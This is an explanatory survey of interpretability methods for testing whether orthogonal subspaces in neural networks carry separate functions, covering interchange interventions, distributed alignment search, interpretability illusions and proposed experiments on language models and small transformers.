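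## What experiments would show that orthogonal subspaces carry separate functions?

Two subspaces can look separate for reasons unrelated to how the model works. The search method may have forced them to be orthogonal, a small sample may have produced a direction by chance, or an intervention may have pushed the model into a state that never occurs naturally. A persuasive experiment has to rule out all three explanations. Most of the available tests involve copying part of a hidden state from one input to another.

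### Copying one component between inputs

In an interchange intervention, researchers run a network on a source input and a base input, copy one component of the source's hidden state into the base run, and check whether the output changes as a hypothesised algorithm predicts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a small network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, p and q, which are each 0 or 1. It has two hidden units,

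h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8.

Suppose h₁ stores p and h₂ stores q. Let input A be (1, 1) and input B be (0, 1). Copying h₁ from A into B should then have the same effect as changing B to (1, 1), so the network should output "true". The hidden states are (0.60, 1.28) for A and (−0.34, 0.94) for B. Copying h₁ gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The hypothesis is wrong, even though the network's output is correct for all four ordinary inputs.

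The network does represent p and q along separate directions, but these are rotated 20 degrees from its units. If we rotate the hidden states back, the first coordinate is p and the second is q. Copying the first coordinate from A into B now gives (1, 1), which corresponds to the hidden state (0.60, 1.28), and the network outputs "true".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the copying. It is 100% for the rotated coordinate and 94% for h₁, which fails on one of the 16 pairs. Even without any intervention it would be 75%, because changing p often doesn't affect the answer. Accuracy on just the four pairs for which the answer should change is more informative. It is 100% for the rotated coordinate, 75% for h₁ and 0% without any intervention.

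Distributed alignment search (DAS) keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to search for the rotation that makes copying the chosen coordinates have the predicted effect as often as possible. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because researchers first propose an algorithm and then search for its variables. They normally have to choose the size of each subspace by hand, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that also learns the size.

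Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ, (w = x) = (y = z). They found subspaces for w = x and y = z with an accuracy of 100%, while the best search over groups of individual units reached 60%. They could not find the identity of w inside the subspace for w = x, so the network seems to store the relation itself. In a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, DAS found a subspace for whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car", but this subspace split almost perfectly into two parts that encoded the two words. A subspace can therefore pass the intervention test and encode something other than the variable the researchers were looking for.

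### Finding each subspace without assuming a right angle

When DAS searches for two variables at once, it assigns each a separate block of rotated coordinates, so the two subspaces are orthogonal by construction. The subspaces in Huang and Hahn's unsupervised search are also orthogonal by construction. Searching for each variable separately removes that constraint, but using rotations still biases the search towards orthogonal variables.

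For example, suppose a network's hidden state is h = a·u + b·v, where u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6. A base input with a = 1 and b = 1 gives the hidden state (1.6, 0.8), and a source input with a = 3 and b = 2 gives (4.2, 1.6). Copying only a from the source into the base should give a = 3 and b = 1, which is (3.6, 0.8). But copying the component along u gives (4.2, 0.8), which corresponds to a = 3.6, because that component also includes part of the source's b. No other single direction works for every pair of inputs either. A search restricted to rotations would therefore score worse on this network than on an orthogonal one, although both store a and b perfectly.

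The solution is to allow any invertible matrix instead of only rotations, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) does in its general description of DAS. Such a matrix can read a with the vector (1, −0.75), so that the reading doesn't depend on b, and write the difference along u. This gives exactly (3.6, 0.8). The angle to report is then the one between u and v, the directions along which a and b are written.

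Researchers should compare that angle with the random and covariance-matched baselines described earlier, and with a third baseline made by repeating the whole search with shuffled labels. The third shows how much overlap the search itself produces, since a search may return similar directions regardless of the labels. Finding no significant difference from these baselines is not enough to show that the subspaces are separate, because a small experiment might miss a real overlap. Researchers should decide beforehand how much extra overlap would count as sharing, and collect enough data to rule out that amount.

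### Testing sufficiency and necessity

Suppose a search has found one subspace for familiar tasks and another for new ones. If the first is sufficient to select a familiar task, copying the activations' component in that subspace from a translation prompt into an antonym prompt should make the model translate. If the first subspace is necessary, removing that component should make the model worse at familiar tasks.

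If removing one subspace mainly harms familiar tasks, that is only weak evidence of separate functions, because familiar tasks might be more sensitive to any damage. A double dissociation, in which removing each of two subspaces harms a different kind of task, rules out this explanation. Yan and colleagues found this pattern in small transformers, but they searched for one subspace only among directions orthogonal to the other, and they reversed components instead of just removing them.

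The controls should match the learned subspace in rank and in how much of the hidden state's norm they remove. In a large model, a random ten-dimensional subspace contains well under 1% of a hidden state's squared length on average. If the learned subspace contains 20%, removing it changes the hidden state much more and has a greater effect on normalisation. A fairer control would remove a subspace built from random combinations of the main directions of variation, chosen to contain the same share of the squared length. Replacing a component with its average over many prompts also disrupts the model less than setting it to zero, which may be an unusual value.

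All these effects have to hold on new data. In Aamir and Bin Adil's pilot, a candidate direction for giving in to pushback appeared to work almost equally well in every layer, but it turned out to be overfitted. Its AUROC on its own training data fell from 0.79 to 0.62 as the sample grew from 52 to 355 conversations. DAS can overfit too. When Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks that performed at chance, it could not control the small ones, but it became more successful as the hidden layer grew far beyond the size of the input. They also report their main accuracies on the data used for the search, so those figures may be somewhat too high.

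Correlations in ordinary text can also make removing a direction look like a failure even when it was the right direction to remove. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that uses the verb "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Removing the direction for grammatical number would leave the identity of the verb, and a classifier could still infer the number from that.

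Guerner and colleagues combine the part of a hidden state inside a concept's subspace with the rest of a hidden state from an unrelated context. They then test whether the subspace contains all the information about the concept and nothing else, and whether the rest of the hidden state contains no information about the concept but preserves other information. With a one-dimensional subspace, they could control grammatical number in text generated by two language models, but not grammatical gender.

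### When an intervention uses the wrong pathway

An intervention can also change the output through a part of the network that is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The third unit transmits x to the output. The first also varies with x but is disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant because it is zero for every input, but an intervention that made it nonzero would change the output.

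Now let the base input be x = 1 and the source input be x = 5. Copying the source's component along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the base's hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The intervention has exactly the predicted effect, but it works by using variation in the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

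They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task, in which the model must choose between two names. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which name came first, once in the residual stream and once among the hidden units of an MLP sublayer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task. The table shows how much copying reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

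| What they copied | MLP sublayer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Component along the direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part in directions that the relevant later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Complete state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP sublayer, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, and copying the complete state slightly strengthened the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the sublayer's weights with random ones. They recommend checking more than the final output and searching in the residual stream, because every earlier update at a token position has to pass through it.

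#### The reply

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) attributes these effects to how networks distribute information, denies that they are illusions, and argues that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, only the direction (0, 2, 1) is connected to the output. The third unit's direction has a component of (0, 0.4, 0.2) along it. Copying along this component raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the test would classify the unit that transmits x as illusory.

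This calculation depends on the length of the remaining part. Makelov and colleagues copy the full component along the remaining direction, which amounts to rescaling that part to length 1. The output is then 5, so the third unit passes the test. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this network rescaling removes it. But the illusory direction then passes too. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and the third unit only 20%. The test therefore cannot identify the right direction in the toy network with either method, which supports Wu and colleagues' more general point. This failure doesn't account for the large difference between the two locations in GPT-2.

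They also argue that the search in the MLP sublayer failed, because copying changed the predicted name in only 4% of cases, compared with about 70% in their own search in the residual stream. But the model strongly preferred the correct name in this task, with typical odds of about 33 to 1. A 46.7% reduction in that preference would lower the odds to about 6 to 1, which is substantial even though the prediction stays the same. The same percentage reduction could mean very little if the preference had started out weak.

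Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues searched for a separate direction for each pair of facts, so each direction only had to produce one particular answer. Wu and colleagues recommend using many examples to find a direction and then testing it on others.

Both groups accept that the labels depend on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the toy network's hidden layer can make the illusory direction play the role of the third unit. Makelov and colleagues reply that attention heads and MLP sublayers do different things in real models, so coordinates that mix them would give less natural explanations.

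#### What disconnected directions do to angles

Disconnected directions also make angles hard to interpret. Suppose two functions use the same direction q, but searches for them return q + 3n₁ and q + 3n₂, where q, n₁ and n₂ are orthogonal vectors of length 1 and later layers ignore n₁ and n₂. The cosine between the two results is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, although the functions share the only direction that matters. Before measuring angles, researchers should therefore remove or reduce the parts that have little effect on later layers. This takes some judgement in the residual stream, because Makelov and colleagues found no direction there that was disconnected from all the later components.

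### Following a change through the later layers

Intervening on the correct subspace can still give misleading results if the intervention produces unnatural hidden states. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods, including a form of DAS, all moved the hidden states of real models away from their natural distribution.

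Edits that produce unnatural activations are harmless to many conclusions if the unnatural part has no effect on later layers. Grant and colleagues built a network to show how such edits can be harmful. Adding the average difference in activations between two classes changes the network's answer as intended, but for one kind of input the change depends entirely on a unit that is inactive for all natural inputs. In an extended version, the same edit has the intended effect in some contexts but produces a third answer in others. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the edited states are from natural ones and testing the intervention in different contexts.

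They also tried a training objective for the search that keeps each edited state close to the average natural state with the same values. Adding a small amount of it to the usual DAS objective brought edited states in a language model closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In an artificial task, they compared a search using only the usual objective with one using only a version of the new one. The distance between edited and natural states was 0.032 with the usual objective and 0.007 with the new one, at about the same accuracy. The new objective's alignments also worked better on classes that the search had not used. Staying close to natural states makes harmful effects less likely but doesn't rule them out.

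To find out whether two functions stay separate after the layer of the intervention, researchers can follow one while changing the other:

1. At every later layer, find the directions that encode function B by varying B in natural inputs.
2. Change the component for function A at an early layer, and record how far the hidden states move along B's directions at every later layer and token position.
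3. Divide this movement by B's natural standard deviation. A shift of 0.2 matters little if the standard deviation is 4, but a lot if it is 0.1.
4. Compare the result with random changes of the same size, which also affect normalisation.
5. Repeat the procedure with A and B exchanged, because the influence may go in only one direction.

This rules out the possibility that two subspaces are orthogonal at one layer but mix later. The test is a layer-by-layer version of the representational independence that Wollschläger and colleagues require. A further test changes A and restores B's original values at every later layer. If A's effect on the output remains the same, that effect does not pass through B.

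Some mixing is necessary when an answer depends on both functions. In Yan and colleagues' Markov model, for example, the separation disappeared in the last layer. Researchers therefore have to specify in advance through which layer they expect the functions to stay separate.

### Testing under new conditions

To test cross-condition generalisation, researchers train a readout under some conditions and test it under others. For example, they might train it to distinguish red from blue squares and test it on circles. A random split into training and test examples does not show whether the readout works in new conditions, because both sets contain the same conditions. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues used cross-condition tests to study abstraction in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, in work they presented at the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019) and published in full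 in 2020.

Suppose a network represents a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle as (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). A linear readout trained on all four can identify colour perfectly. A readout trained only on squares uses the difference between the first two coordinates, which is zero for both circles. The network represents the colour of every object, but along different directions for squares and circles.

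*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes how a shared representation can develop. The task had two contexts, each indicated by one colour in the first set of stimuli and a different colour in the second. Early in learning, a neuron's context preference in the first set did not predict its preference in the second (r = −0.15). By the end, the preferences were correlated (r = 0.37), and a classifier trained to identify context in one set also worked on the other.

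Successful transfer does not prove orthogonality. In the earlier example with four hidden states, a classifier trained to identify a while b is −1 also works when b is +1 if the cosine ρ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Changing b from −1 to +1 shifts every score by 2ρ, so researchers can detect overlap from the shift even when the classifier remains accurate. They could make intervention tests more demanding in a similar way, by finding a subspace using one group of tasks and intervening on it in another.

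### Comparing a model with a known algorithm

*Identifying latent algorithms in Transformers via RASP* (ICML 2026) looks for the causes of OOD generalisation in transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. For each task, it uses a program in RASP-L, a programming language whose operations correspond to steps a transformer can perform. The researchers train linear probes to find the program's intermediate results in the model's activations. The probes found these results for several algorithms, and interventions showed that the probes' subspaces were crucial for high accuracy.

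Removing a subspace and testing whether the model still generalises links generalisation to that subspace more directly than measuring an angle does. But a subspace can be crucial for a task without having a separate function. For example, a model might count the ones in a string and then decide whether the count is even. Removing the count would disrupt the answer whether or not the model also used the same directions for something else. Replacing a count of 4 with 7 would be more informative. If the subspace carries only the count, the answer should change from "even" to "odd", while intermediate results that don't depend on the count should stay the same.

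### Proposed experiment: familiar and altered tasks in a language model

The proposed experiment would test for a double dissociation in Qwen2.5-7B, one of the pretrained models that Yan and colleagues studied without interventions. The model solves enough of their unnatural task variants that a drop in performance would be detectable.

Many unnatural tasks contain familiar ones. For example, to write the opposite of a word backwards, a model first has to find the opposite, so removing a subspace for familiar tasks should harm performance even if the reversal has its own subspace. The main comparison should avoid such combinations. It should also use the same mix of meaning and spelling tasks in the familiar and unnatural groups, because meaning and spelling may use different subspaces regardless of familiarity.

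| | Meaning | Spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Translate the word into French | Write the word in capitals |
| Altered | Answer "blue" for animals and "seven" for tools | Write the word twice |

Each of the four groups would contain about a dozen tasks, with similar accuracy and answer length across groups. Half the tasks would be used to find the subspaces and half to test them. Two unrestricted searches at the same middle layer would each look for a subspace of, say, eight dimensions. One would look for a subspace whose removal harms familiar tasks, and the other for a subspace whose removal harms altered tasks. Neither search would favour subspaces whose removal spares the other kind of task.

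The researchers would then replace each component with its average over all prompts and measure how much of the benefit from the prompt's examples disappears. The controls would be random subspaces of equal rank and norm, and subspaces from searches with shuffled task labels. The result would be positive only if averaging out each component harmed its own kind of task much more than the controls did, and reduced the benefit on the other kind by no more than a limit set in advance, such as 10%.

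If removing the second subspace harmed only the altered tasks used to find it, the model would have directions for particular tasks but no shared subspace for unfamiliar ones. If the damage depended on the table's columns rather than its rows, the subspaces would separate meaning from spelling instead. If removing either subspace had little effect, the model might store copies of the information elsewhere, so researchers should repeat the test at several layers and token positions at once before concluding that the subspaces are unnecessary.

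### Proposed experiment: training with different angles

To test whether orthogonality causes generalisation, researchers have to change the angle between subspaces without changing the data. One experiment would train small transformers on artificial sequences. Each sequence lists ten yes-or-no attributes in random order, followed by a summary token and a question about one attribute. The question and answer positions can attend to each other and to the summary token but not to the list, so the summary token's hidden state has to hold all ten attributes.

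For two of the attributes, a and b, the training data would contain only three of the four combinations. The OOD test would ask about a and b in sequences with the missing combination. The training loss would include the penalty

λ · (cos(u, v) − ρ*)²

where u is the average change in the summary's hidden state when a switches from no to yes, v is the corresponding change for b, and ρ* is the target cosine. The researchers can calculate both changes from the three permitted combinations. They would train models with targets of −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, using the same data, starting weights and penalty strength, and repeat this with many random seeds. Additional runs without a penalty would show which angle the models learn on their own.

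A penalty might harm generalisation simply by making training harder. To rule this out, the experiment should include two versions of the training data, one missing (+,+) and the other missing (+,−). In the example with four hidden states, a cosine of −0.8 led to an error only when (+,+) was missing, and a cosine of 0.8 led to one only when (+,−) was missing. Interference would produce this reversal, whereas harder training should affect both versions similarly. The experiment should record probabilities as well as accuracy, because at cosines of ±0.4 the simple classifier still gets every answer right but with less confidence in one version.

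The models' in-distribution loss has to match too. Researchers could compare the models when each first reaches the same loss on new sequences with permitted combinations. But some models may need longer training to reach that loss, and the extra training could affect generalisation, so researchers should also compare the models after the same number of training steps.

A model could satisfy the penalty by adding disconnected components, so the researchers should measure the angle again using only the parts that affect later layers. They should also check that a sum of one vector per attribute describes the hidden states equally well at every target, since otherwise the experiment would vary additivity as well as orthogonality. For the missing combination, they should check whether the hidden state is close to the expected sum. If it isn't, the error may come from how the model represents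 the combination rather than from interference in the readout.

The prediction comes from a linear classifier with fixed hidden states. A transformer can adapt its hidden states and process them with nonlinear layers, so it might generalise equally well at every angle. That result would show that orthogonality is unnecessary in this setting, even if it often accompanies generalisation elsewhere.

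### What each claim predicts

| Claim | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of information have separate representations | Subspaces found independently overlap no more than random, covariance-matched and shuffled-label baselines | On new data, the overlap is clearly above all three baselines, even after removing parts that later layers ignore |
| The model computes with them separately | Removing each subspace harms only its own function, and changing one leaves the other unaffected until the layer where the task has to combine them | Natural-looking changes to one subspace alter the other function before that layer, by more than random changes of equal size |
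| Separation causes OOD generalisation | With the same data and in-distribution loss, changing the angle changes accuracy or confidence on missing combinations in the predicted direction | Accuracy and confidence on missing combinations are the same at every angle, although checks confirm that the angles differ in directions that later layers use |
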